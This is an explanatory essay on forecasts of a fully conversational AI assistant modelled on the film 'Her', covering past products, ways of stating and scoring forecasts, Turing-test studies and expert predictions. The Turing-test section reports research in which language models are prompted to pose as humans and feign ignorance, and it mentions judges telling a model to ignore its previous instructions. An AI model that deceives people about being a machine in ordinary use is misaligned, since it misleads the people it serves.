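# How close is a fully conversational AI assistant? What experts predicted and how to judge their forecasts

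## What a conversational assistant is, and what forms a forecast can take

A conversational assistant is a computer system that converses freely, remembers its user over months and carries out everyday tasks for them. Computer companies have been promising one since at least the 1980s, but the best-known depiction is Spike Jonze's film *Her*, which opened in the United States in December 2013. Reporters have since asked AI researchers about the film to find out how far off such an assistant is. The answers have ranged from "soon" to "decades away", and some of the years forecasters named for such a system, including 2025, have now passed.

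In the film, Theodore Twombly, a lonely man who writes personal letters on behalf of strangers, installs a new operating system that names itself Samantha. She starts as a secretary. According to *Boy Uploads Girl*, Grantland's review of the film, she sorts his email, looks things up, proofreads his letters and arranges a date with a woman from a dating site. The Ringer's *How Prophetic Was 'Her'?* (2023) adds that she clears out his inbox unasked and watches the world through his phone's camera, chatting with him about the family at the next table. Later she gathers his best letters into a book and finds a publisher. The two fall in love. By the end she is talking to thousands of people at once, and she leaves with the other operating systems for somewhere she cannot explain to him.

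Within weeks of the film's release, writers were using Samantha as a standard for real assistants. In January 2014, Refinery29's *Virtual Assistants Like Her‘s Samantha Are In Our Future* (2014) complained that Apple's Siri was no match for her, and reported what a New York magazine writer had heard when he asked around Silicon Valley when she would arrive. The same month, Hempel's *Could Watson and Siri love like Her’s Samantha?* (2014) compared Siri and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson with her. Hempel thought the film appealed to people because it showed technology as it was already evolving, whereas older films had shown robots from a distant future. Writers were still making the comparison in 2025, when Quartz's *The movie 'Her' imagined perfect AI companions. We built manipulative ones instead* (2025) called the film "a measuring stick".

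Samantha is an imprecise benchmark because she is a secretary, a friend, a lover, possibly a conscious being and finally something far beyond human. An expert who answers "soon" may have a different version of her in mind from one who answers "never". The mathematician Stephen Wolfram recognized this problem early. Dice (2014) relayed his view that the challenge was to "define the meaningful product", and that building a powerful AI was not necessarily the hard part, given enough engineers.

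### Six abilities

The Samantha of the first half of the film, the one who would be useful on a Tuesday morning, comes apart into six abilities.

- Hearing and speaking. The assistant turns speech into words despite noise and accents, and answers in a voice that people can bear to listen to.
- Taking turns naturally. It can tell a finished sentence from a pause for thought, copes with interruptions and replies about as quickly as a person would.
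- Remembering over months. It knows in October what the user said about a sister in March, and brings it up when it matters.
- Acting on the user's behalf. It sends the email, books the table and moves the meeting. Mistakes cost more here than in conversation, because other people receive the email.
- Everyday common sense. It knows what nobody bothers to state, for instance that a vegetarian's birthday dinner should not be at a steakhouse.
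- Reading people. It picks up mood, sarcasm and what someone is avoiding. Samantha notices that a remark by Theodore's former wife still hurts him, although her remedy, a stranger who will stand in as her body, goes badly.

The list leaves out love and consciousness. Jackie Fenn, an analyst whom the research firm Gartner interviewed for *Could "Her" Happen?* (2014), made a similar distinction. She went through speech, conversation, humour and the reading of emotion one at a time, and treated consciousness as a separate, harder problem that comes afterwards.

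### The products up to 2022

Apple's 1987 video Knowledge Navigator shows a fictional assistant with nearly all six abilities. A small team made the video in six weeks for about $60,000. In it, a professor comes home and uses a tablet computer on which a butler in a bow tie reads out his messages, helps him compile data on deforestation in the Amazon and connects him to a colleague. Details in the dialogue place the scene in September 2011, which makes the video an unintentional forecast.

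Apple launched Siri in October 2011, startlingly close to the predicted date, but the prediction missed on the product itself, because Siri had only a little of what the butler had. Apple (2011) announced a beta version, in three languages, that could make calls, send messages, set reminders and search the web. In one showcase example, Siri matched the question "Will I need an umbrella this weekend?" to a weather forecast. Metz (2011), in *It's not an iPhone 5, but so what?*, reviewed Siri for the Associated Press and liked it. It coped with ordinary phrasing and took dictation well, though Metz had to enunciate and speak the punctuation aloud, and could not open particular websites by voice. Siri answered personal questions with jokes or changed the subject. More than two years later, Hempel still found it "frustratingly deficient".

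Amazon's Alexa brought the same idea into the home in 2014, in a loudspeaker called the Echo. It could hear a command from across the room, play music, set timers and switch on lights. Most exchanges were a single command and a single reply. A father who bought Google's rival speaker for Christmas 2017 wrote in a comment on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's blog that his family soon reached its limits, for example when trying to send an email. *The evolution of conversational AI*, an account of a 2019 panel from SRI, the research institute where Siri began, reports that this generation of assistants frustrated users who asked questions outside the system's frame of reference, and could not tell when a conversation was failing. Karen Myers, who directed SRI's AI centre, said agents were still some way from acting as "delegates" on open-ended tasks.

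Google Duplex, demonstrated in May 2018, focused on turn-taking. It telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings, often saying "um" and "mm-hmm". Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex’s Chatter Is Not Quite Human* reported that Google had trained it on recordings of phone calls, along with facts such as the time of day and the purpose of the call. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) presented it as a step towards the old goal of natural conversation with computers. In 2019 Google confirmed to the New York Times, as TechRadar reported, that in ordinary use people began about 25% of the calls and had to step in on 15% of those the software began. On those figures, roughly 64 calls in 100 needed no human help.

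OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reversed the pattern. ChatGPT could converse on almost any subject, draft a letter, explain a joke and revise its answer when the user objected. But it worked only in text, remembered nothing from one chat to the next, and could not send the letter or book a table. It also fluently stated invented facts. And it waited for the user to begin, a gap that Gizmodo had noticed earlier that year when comparing Samantha with LaMDA, a Google chatbot. OpenAI added voice to ChatGPT in September 2023, as The Ringer noted. Assistants that act for their users took longer, and *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* (Siegler, 2026) still described a race to build a good one.

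### Narrow performance and general understanding

Duplex is a clear example of the difference between handling one kind of conversation and conversing generally, a distinction that matters throughout this subject. Its engineers, quoted in Marketing Mag, said that it needed deep training in each domain and "cannot carry out general conversations". If a new receptionist booked a restaurant table smoothly by phone, we could safely assume that they could also ring a plumber, apologise to a client or explain over lunch why the restaurant was a poor choice, but we could not infer those abilities from a booking made by Duplex.

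Narrow performance is doing well on one defined task or test. General understanding is competence that carries over to related and unfamiliar situations, as a person's usually does. A demonstration shows only narrow performance, but an audience used to people assumes general understanding as well, which can mislead forecasters. World Economic Forum's *Google’s AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018) introduced Duplex as something that could make virtual assistants as capable as humans. An expert who revised a forecast based on that description would have changed it too much.

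The range of subjects an assistant can discuss is also separate from whether it has the six abilities. ChatGPT in 2022 could discuss far more subjects than Duplex, but it could not make a phone call, as Duplex could.

### The forms a forecast takes

Every forecast of this kind has a probability curve behind it, even if the forecaster hasn't thought about it. For any future date, the curve gives the probability that the event will have happened by then. It starts near zero and never falls. If the forecaster thinks the event may never happen, it levels off below 100%. The usual forms of forecast are points on this curve, or hints about where the points lie.

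Suppose that, at the start of 2020, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some well-defined assistant will exist by the start of 2025, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045. Straight lines between these points give the probabilities for the dates in between.

| By the start of | Probability | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | stated |
| 2027 | 26% | 10 + (2/5 × 40) |
| 2030 | 50% | stated |
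| 2036 | 66% | 50 + (6/15 × 40) |
| 2045 | 90% | stated |

A journalist would probably print this as "2030". A single date is the most common form of forecast and the least informative. Kurzweil (2013), in *Our personal AI companions of the future*, placed Samantha at 2029. A reader cannot tell from the date alone whether 2029 is the year by which he thought the odds were even, the single most likely year, or a year by which he felt nearly sure. He did give a margin for some of the film's lesser gadgets, 2020 "give or take a couple of years".

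In his predictions of 1 January 2018, which were meant to be checked, Brooks used two kinds of date. "NET 2023" means "no earlier than 2023", so the curve stays close to zero until then. "BY 2027" means that the event will have happened by 2027, so the curve is close to the top by then. Brooks gave this window, 2023 to 2027, for the emergence of AI's "next big thing" after deep learning. He attached no percentages. If NET marks the 10% point and BY the 90% point, the invented forecaster's view becomes "NET 2025, BY 2045". A stricter reading puts NET at 5%, which moves the first date back to the middle of 2022. Nobody could recover the forecaster's even-odds year, 2030, from the window alone.

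A NET date without a BY date is also one-sided, since only an early arrival can prove it wrong. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from July 2026, Brooks says he now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them "not wrong". His entry for a conversational agent with long-term context gives NET 2023 for a laboratory demonstration, but only "2025", with no label, for deployment to ordinary users. He probably meant NET there too, since other entries in his table put it before the deployment date, but as printed, 2025 could be the earliest date, the latest date or a best guess.

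Surveys usually ask for probabilities directly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. Some questions asked how likely an event was within 10, 25 and 50 years, and others asked for the years in which its chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In principle, both wordings give points on the same curve. The invented forecaster would answer "50%" when asked about 2030, and "2030" when asked when the chance reaches 50%. Real respondents were less consistent, an example of a framing effect.

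Three points don't determine the shape of the curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's answers, choosing the one with the smallest total squared distance from the three points. The choice of shape can matter a good deal. Suppose we know only that a forecaster in 2020 gives even odds by 2030. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 6.7% a year (1 − 0.5^(1/10)), which implies 29% by 2025. The forecaster in the table also gave even odds by 2030, but only 10% by 2025.

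A full curve also lets readers update the forecast when a date passes. If the assistant has not appeared by the start of 2030, the forecaster in the table has 50 points of probability left. Sixteen of those fall before 2036, so the chance of arrival by then is now 16/50, or 32%. Missing the 2030 date does not discredit the forecaster, who gave it only even odds. Once the outcome is known, readers can also grade the probabilities with a measure such as the Brier score.

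A group forecast also needs a convention for combining individual answers. If three experts give 2028, 2035 and 2080 as their even-odds years, the median, or middle answer, is 2035. The mean is about 2048, because the latest answer raises it. Grace and colleagues instead averaged the experts' probability curves. If the three experts put the chance by 2035 at 80%, 50% and 5%, the averaged curve is at 45% in that year and reaches 50% somewhat later. The median in their paper is a point on that averaged curve, which need not match the middle expert's answer.

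With the terms in place, judging an answer to "how close is it?" takes seven steps:

1. Turn the question into one that a written rule can settle.
2. Collect what individual experts said, in their own words and with the dates on which they said it.
3. Read the surveys of researchers, wording included.
4. Separate narrow performance from general understanding in the evidence.
5. Check what assistants can do in late 2026, ability by ability.
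6. Score the forecasts that have come due.
7. Decide how much weight the next one deserves.

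## Turning "how close are we?" into a question that can be settled

Nobody can check a forecast until someone has written down what would count as the event. Forecasters call this rule a resolution criterion, and applying it to decide whether the event happened is called resolving the forecast. For conversational assistants, people have mostly used three kinds of criterion: whether people mistake the machine for a human, whether it can do a human's job, and whether it can keep up a relationship with somebody over time. The same software can pass for human in a five-minute conversation with a stranger but fail to recognize him the next day, so two experts who agree on every fact about it can disagree about whether the assistant has arrived.

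### Being mistaken for a human

The oldest criterion comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who described a parlour game in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman, then says which is which. The man tries to pass for a woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a computer took the man's place. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) uses this as the pass mark, so the computer has to fool people as often as the man does.

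In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass. The two dates, roughly 2000 and no earlier than 2052, are compatible. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time still does much better than chance, so Turing could expect computers to reach that level long before they passed.

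In 2014 the organisers of a public event treated the 70% figure as the pass mark anyway and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to forgive its odd English. Turing's 70% forecast seems to have come true about two decades late. From 1991 to 2019 the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, offered a silver medal for fooling half the judges in a three-player game, and nobody won it. By 2023 players of an online game called *Human or Not?* identified chatbots only 60% of the time, though they had two minutes instead of five.

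### The bet on 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet with a much stricter rule. Kurzweil says a computer will pass the Turing test before the end of 2029, and Kapor says none will. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002).

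A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and a third whom those two choose. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours apiece, so a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories.

The computer then has to clear two hurdles. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. Suppose the judges rank the four like this:

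| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The computer would fail even if the first two judges called it human, because it has matched only foil C. The ranking stops a machine from passing just because the judges call everyone human.

A session consists of at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify whether the computer must pass one, most or all of them. The committee would have to decide this, preferably before anyone has seen a result.

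The bet is still open, and no official session appears to have taken place. Kurzweil did not try to claim the money after the Goostman announcement. He found that chatbot lacking and expected a long run of dubious claims. He later told Science Friday that he stood by 2029 and that most people now expected an AI to pass the test sooner. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet, and 525 forecasters have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

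### What recent Turing tests found

Controlled experiments so far have been much shorter than the bet requires. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two, and the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a third. The first two involved 126 undergraduates and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge had five minutes to question a human and a machine side by side on a split screen. The typical game lasted eight messages.

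The researchers tested the language models with two prompts. In the first, they instructed the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some recent news. In the second, they added a persona, a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat its human rival in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. The researchers also entered ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were paying attention. ELIZA won 23% of its games.

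Five minutes may be too short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games of fifteen minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which had also played the shorter games, won 56%. LLaMa offers the cleaner comparison because the model and persona stayed the same. Among Prolific participants, its win rate fell from 65% to 56% when the time tripled. The drop could be due to chance, but its direction is what one would expect if longer conversations help the judges.

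Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got the opposite result. In 37 games at a New Zealand university, judges took about 14 minutes on average and identified the computer 36 times. The researchers also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, and judges were right in only 16 of 37 games, so the computer failed badly by Turing's own standard. But the model was GPT-4-Turbo, which was old by the time they revised the paper in August 2026, and they prompted it to write formally, in no more than two sentences. Longer games in the study were no more likely to end in a correct answer. The model and the prompt may explain the gap between the two teams' results better than the time limit does.

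*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) moved the test to Finnish, where the researchers had expected a model to struggle. Judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and were undecided on the other three. The model met the researchers' preregistered pass mark.

| Test | Machine | Judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% |
| | LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 44% |
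| | LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 62% |
| | GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% |
| | ELIZA | 77% |
| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 41% |
| | LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 44% |
| | ELIZA | 83% |
| *Cultural Competence in Context* | a language model, in Finnish | 47% |
| Temtsin and colleagues, no limit | GPT-4-Turbo | 97% |

Whether a machine passes depends as much on the pass mark as on the machine. Under Turing's figure, a machine passes if judges identify it correctly no more than 70% of the time. Even the models without a persona meet that standard in the five-minute games. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, nearly meets it with Prolific judges, who identified it correctly only 73% of the time. Some judges thought ELIZA was the human because it was too rude to match their idea of an AI. A threshold that ELIZA can almost reach is a weak measure of progress.

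The usual modern pass mark, that judges do no better than chance, has a different weakness. Researchers count a machine as passing if they find no statistically significant difference from chance, and the fewer games they play, the more likely they are to miss a real difference. In the Finnish test, judges were right in 17 of 33 decided verdicts, which is consistent with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Jones and Bergen's results are less vulnerable to this problem because their judges did detect ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half its games.

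Current models can pass for human strangers in a short typed chat, given suitable instructions, but this tests only some of the six abilities that make up a useful Samantha. A text-only test leaves out hearing and speaking, and an interface that allows one message at a time handles the turn-taking. Speech is still harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, human judges were right 73% of the time overall. Fifteen minutes is too short to show whether a machine can remember anything for months, and these games didn't include tasks such as sending an email or booking a table.

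The test can even reward behavior that would be a flaw in an assistant. One of the most reliable reasons judges gave for picking the real human was that the person didn't know something any AI should know, so a machine has to feign ignorance to win. Judges made small talk in 61% of their games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

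Whether a machine passes also depends on who is judging. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) points out that standard Turing tests don't distinguish between messages that contain no clue to the machine's nature and messages with clues that the judges overlook. Jones and Bergen found that judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. The researchers have yet to test experts, judges with money at stake, judges who have practised, or conversations of an hour or more.

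### Doing a human job

Employers usually care more about whether the work gets done than about whether customers can tell who did it. The 2016 survey of AI researchers defined several milestones by whether the work gets done, including one about telephone banking.

Jones and Bergen connect the two criteria by describing the Turing test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person. They suggest that current models could take over, unnoticed, the parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations. This covers only some of the work in a job like a travel agent's, which also requires booking the right flight.

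Arguments about this criterion tend to concern how much of the job the software must handle and how much help it may have. Duplex handled about 64% of calls without human help, so it would have met the rule "handles most restaurant calls alone" but fallen far short of "handles 95% of them alone". Such wording can also have financial consequences. Temtsin and colleagues mention that Microsoft and OpenAI have been at odds over what "artificial general intelligence" means in a $13 billion contract.

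Many conversational jobs also leave out what made Samantha attractive. A personal assistant gets better at the job by knowing one person well, whereas a bank's telephone agent talks to strangers with their files on the screen.

### Sustaining a relationship over time

Rodney Brooks's forecast of 1 January 2018 comes closest to this third criterion. He predicted a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and "does not easily fall into recognizable and repeated patterns". He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025.

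Brooks was right to give separate dates, because a demonstration and a product are different events. The 2016 survey used a still weaker standard, "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build the thing in less than a year if it chose to. An assistant might be feasible in 2024, demonstrated in 2026 and deployed in 2029, and three experts who named those three years could all be right. For a robot that can find its way around a cluttered American home, Brooks's earliest dates were 2026 for a demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. He allowed only two years between demonstration and product for the conversational agent because millions of people already had a Google or Amazon speaker to run it on.

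Brooks has graded this forecast three times. In 2023, he found that nobody had met it (Brooks, 2023). As far as he could tell, no one had connected ChatGPT or its relatives to speech, and the text versions had shown no understanding of their dealings with a particular person over time. A year later, he wrote that half of it had happened. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and he thought it didn't fall into recognizable patterns, but it had no updatable memory beyond its "token buffer", the recent text that the model works from. In January 2026, he concluded, "I was too optimistic" (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

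He may have judged himself too harshly. His complaint about memory was accurate when he made it in January 2024, but it was out of date within weeks. OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT that February, and from April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on a user's past conversations. Such software stores notes and old messages outside the model and puts the relevant ones back into the buffer. So by the end of 2025 people could buy an assistant that carried at least some context from one month to the next. One could argue that this met the literal wording of his 2018 forecast in the year he named.

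Brooks himself has a more demanding idea of context in mind. He says that language models need "some form of episodic memory" besides the buffer, and probably a way for the model itself to keep learning from what happens to it. He acknowledges that people are working on this, but thinks they are still some way from a coherent agent that talks as if it understood human lives, emotions and expectations. In the same scorecard, he says models lack an ongoing understanding of the world, which includes knowing what should be the same as yesterday and what has probably changed. Suppose a user says in March that her mother is in hospital. An assistant with good notes can bring this up in June, but a friend would also realise that the mother had probably gone home or died by then, and would choose the next question carefully.

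That is a serious argument about what an assistant needs, and it may be the one that matters to someone who wants a companion or a carer, but it is much weaker as a reading of the forecast. Brooks has kept the 2018 wording but changed the criteria he checks it against. In 2023 and 2024 he counted speech, which the forecast never mentioned, and in 2026 he brought in understanding of human emotions and expectations. His verdict makes sense for the agent he had in mind, but "partly met" seems fairer for the one he described.

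If the unlabelled "2025" meant "no earlier than 2025", a late arrival would not count against him. But when he called himself too optimistic, he treated 2025 as the expected year of arrival.

### When it looks as if it has happened

In January 2025, Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" to his scorecard for cases in which the public thinks an event has happened and he thinks it hasn't. These achievements look like the thing he said would take longer, but fall short of what people had promised, usually because humans are quietly helping.

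His main example is the driverless taxi. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can tell them what to do, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars sometimes ask for a "confirmation check" at dark signals, and that these requests had piled up. His other example is the term "flying car", because its meaning has changed. It used to mean something that could both drive on a road and fly, but companies now apply it to electric helicopters without wheels.

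Brooks has not applied the category to his conversational agent, though it would suit an assistant whose bookings were secretly made by a call centre. The distinction is useful because Duplex, for example, looked more independent on stage than it was in use, and anyone scoring a forecast about it would want to know that. But the category also lets a forecaster who predicted "later" still count as right after everyone else thinks the technology has arrived, and Brooks says openly that he wants credit for accuracy in such cases.

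In July 2026 he loosened one of his rules. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and by "driverless" he had meant without any human help. He now counts services with remote operators, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. The change does not favor him, since it makes his forecast easier to prove wrong. Still, he had to make it eight years late because the original wording did not say how much human help was allowed.

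### A model question

A question about conversational assistants can deal with most of these disputes in advance. Here is one attempt:

*By 31 December 2028, will an assistant that any adult in the United States can buy have worked for 100 users for six months each, without hidden human help, and have served at least 50 of them as well as a paid human assistant would, in the opinion of three judges?*

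Each clause needs a sentence or two of small print.

| Clause | Small print | Dispute it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The trial must finish by 31 December 2028, so it must start by the end of June. | Whether "soon" has passed, and whether a trial under way counts |
| On sale | Any adult can buy it, with no waiting list. | Feasible, demonstrated or deployed |
| Users | The organisers draw 100 adults at random from volunteers. The company has no say. | Whether the company picked easy customers |
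| Length of use | Six months. A fifth of the tasks depend on something the user said at least three months earlier. | Whether a good short chat is enough, and what counts as memory |
| Human help | No person carries out or corrects the assistant's work, apart from the user. | Hemming and hawing |
| Comparison | A remote human assistant gets the same tasks, information and access to accounts. | Whether the rival is an ideal secretary, an average one or Samantha |
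| Judges | The optimist names one, the sceptic names another, and those two choose the third. They see the finished work without knowing who did it. | Who decides, and whether they are grading their own forecast |

The memory clause would have spared Brooks some trouble, because under it the judges score what the assistant remembers, whether it keeps notes, has episodic memory or retrains itself every night. If the user mentioned in March that she had fallen out with her sister, and the assistant seats them together at a dinner in September, the judges will mark it down.

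The method for choosing judges comes from the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. The judges should be people, because *Human or Machine?* tried nine AI models as judges of spoken conversations and they were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for humans. In some tests, a machine passes if researchers fail to find a difference, which is more likely in a small trial. The rule of 50 users out of 100 avoids this problem. A smaller trial would give a less reliable answer, but it wouldn't make passing automatic. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 users, and would be about 15 with 40.

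The wages alone for such a trial would come to $325,000 if each human assistant worked five hours a week at $25 an hour. A forecaster who can't afford that could cut the trial to 40 users, or survey customers instead and accept more disagreement afterwards.

People who ask how far off Samantha is usually have a capable person in mind, so the question should state that comparison. Otherwise, each reader will supply a different one. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an argument published in *Science* against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. That seems right for many purposes, because an assistant that is always available and answers in two seconds may be worth having even if its judgement is worse than a secretary's.

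Adding these clauses should lower the probability, as two Metaculus questions roughly illustrate. One is about the bet, and the other is about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. Metaculus (2022) gives a central estimate of 10 May 2029 for the second, which puts the chance of a pass before 2030 only a little above even, compared with 85% for the bet. A journalist could describe either question as "the Turing test by 2029", since both concern a machine that passes for human in conversation.

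## Collecting what individual experts said

Most forecasts of a Samantha-like assistant come from interviews. A reporter asks about the film, the expert answers in a sentence or two, and the reporter prints part of the answer. Hardly any of these experts wrote their forecasts down to be checked later, as Brooks did. To compare the forecasts, a reader has to record the same details for each one: who spoke, when, what the forecast was about, what date it gave, how confident the speaker was, what had to happen first and what the speaker stood to gain. It also helps to note whether the wording is the expert's or the reporter's, because reporters often paraphrase the part that contains the date.

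### One interview as a record

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made one of the best-known predictions, that computers would have "common sense" within a decade. The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) opened with it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Geoffrey Hinton |
| Date of statement | 21 May 2015 |
| Object | Common sense and, separately, computers that people count among their friends |
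| Forecast date | Common sense within a decade, so by May 2025. Friendship "not long afterwards", which has no due date |
| Confidence | No probability. The reporter wrote that Hinton saw a plausible path |
| Conditions | "Thought vectors" must work for reasoning as well as for translation |
| Interest | Google had hired him two years earlier to help develop such systems |
| Whose words | The reporter's, for both dates |

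The reporter's direct quotes from Hinton contain no dates. He said of future programs, "Basically, they'll have common sense", and of their users, "I don't see why you shouldn't grow quite attached to them."

Hinton's reasoning was unusually concrete. In its translation research, Google represented each word as a list of numbers, which were adjusted in training until they reflected how people use the word. Arithmetic on these lists produced sensible results. For example, Paris minus France plus Italy gave Rome. Hinton wanted to do the same for whole sentences, representing each thought as a list of numbers. He expected this to help with both natural conversation and leaps of logic. The work was at an early stage, though, and nothing in the method leads to a figure of ten years, which was his judgement or the reporter's summary of it.

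He also thought some of Samantha's abilities would come sooner than others. A flirtatious program would "probably be quite simple", while irony would be hard. Hinton never gave a date for Samantha as a whole, although people often cite this interview as his forecast for *Her*.

### Turning words into due dates

"Within ten years" gives a BY date ten years after the interview, and "not for thirty years" gives a NET date thirty years after it. "Decades" must mean at least two, so it gives a NET date twenty years after the interview and no BY date. "Eventually" and "not far off" give no date.

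These calculations depend on knowing when the person spoke, and the date on the page can be wrong. The copy of Kurzweil's review of *Her* in his online library is dated 1 January 2013, almost a year before the film opened. Souppouris (2014), in *Celebrated futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks Her will be a reality by 2029*, covered the review for The Verge on 18 February 2014, so it belongs to that month. The error doesn't affect Kurzweil's own forecast, because he named a calendar year. But Souppouris also wrote that such companions could exist "within 15 years", which means by 2028 if counted from the date on the page and by 2029 if counted from the correct one.

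iTnews' *When we'll talk to computers (and they'll talk to us)* has two of the shortest forecasts on record and carries no date. It does describe as recent an IBM speech-recognition record, an error rate of 5.5%, which IBM announced in March 2017. I*Tnews* turned this into "5.5 percent accuracy", a reminder to be careful with its paraphrases.

### The answers of early 2014

Kurzweil gave the most precise date, placing Samantha at 2029, "when the leap to human-level AI would be reasonably believable". He had already staked his bet with Kapor on that year. He seems to have treated Samantha as a case of human-level AI and reused that date, rather than working out how long an assistant would take to build. If a useful assistant needs less than human-level AI, it could arrive well before 2029 without proving him wrong.

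He bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He expects human-level AI, once it exists, to roughly double in capability each year. He used this rule to criticise the film, in which Samantha outgrows Theodore within about a year. At one doubling a year, a thousandfold improvement takes ten years (2^10 = 1,024). He also thought the film was wrong to leave her without a body, since displays worn on the eye could give her a visible one. He dated some lesser gadgets to around 2020, including the game character who insults Theodore and cameras the size of a freckle.

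Kurzweil had several interests in the outcome. He worked at Google and held patents on a system for touching people in virtual reality, and the bet and much of his reputation depended on his 2029 forecast.

Jackie Fenn gave no year. Gartner introduced her interview by saying that the day when a computer knows its user better than any human does is "not as far off as you may think", but a reader who had expected such a computer in 2100 could count its arrival in 2080 as confirmation. Fenn argued that many of Samantha's abilities already existed, including speech recognition and some conversation, and that once a computer can learn from new information, nothing stops it from eventually doing a task better than a person. Even if she was right that such a companion is possible, we can't infer from this how fast computers will learn, and she expected humour and creativity to be harder. Gartner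 sells advice to executives, and Fenn urged them to review every year or two which tasks still needed people, so the company had some interest in the technology seeming close.

Two start-up founders, Tim Tuttle of Expect Labs and D. Scott Phoenix of Vicarious, seem to have been far more cautious, judging by a second-hand account. Refinery29 summarized what they had told New York magazine's Kevin Roose. It first said that personable AI would not arrive "within the next 30 years, at least", which means 2044 at the earliest. A few sentences later, it put the wait at "a couple of decades", which means about 2034. The summary merges the two men's views, so a reader can't tell whether they disagreed or the writer was imprecise.

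Tuttle gave his reason in his own words. He said that people learn language through their senses, and that they understand "heavy thoughts" and "light thoughts" because they have felt both, which Siri hasn't. Phoenix's position is more surprising, because his company, Vicarious, was trying to build this kind of AI. *In development* (Mangalindan, 2015) describes Vicarious as aspiring to a *Her*-like level of intelligence, with $70 million from backers including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Phoenix's long forecast deserves some extra credit because someone in his position might be expected to promise early results, though it also suits a research company that doesn't want investors to expect a product next year.

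Other well-known people gave no date, so their statements can never be late. In The Daily Beast's *Can Robots Fall in Love, and Why Would They?*, Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, said that computers would "eventually" be able to act just as if they were falling in love. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought a computer could really love "in principle", but that building one would be "beyond hard".

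Norvig's account of how it might happen differs from Kurzweil's. He imagined a company that builds calendar software, finds that people like talking to it, and keeps making it more conversational to please them. "We might just sort of get there, not by aiming for it," he said. On this view, Samantha could emerge from a series of product improvements, without anyone first solving human-level AI.

### From "decades away" to "two to five years"

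Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, took the opposite view to Norvig's. In 2015 he told Business Insider by email that something like *Her* was "not entirely implausible" but that "We are decades away" (*Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*). Facebook had just introduced an assistant called M, which could book dinner and suggest anniversary presents, so he had a commercial reason to sound more hopeful.

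In the same exchange he said researchers had "no idea" what obstacles stood between them and human-like AI, so its arrival was very hard to predict. The main obstacle he could see was getting machines to learn without people labelling every example. His uncertainty about the obstacles is a little at odds with his answer of "decades", which can only be a guess if nobody knows how many there are.

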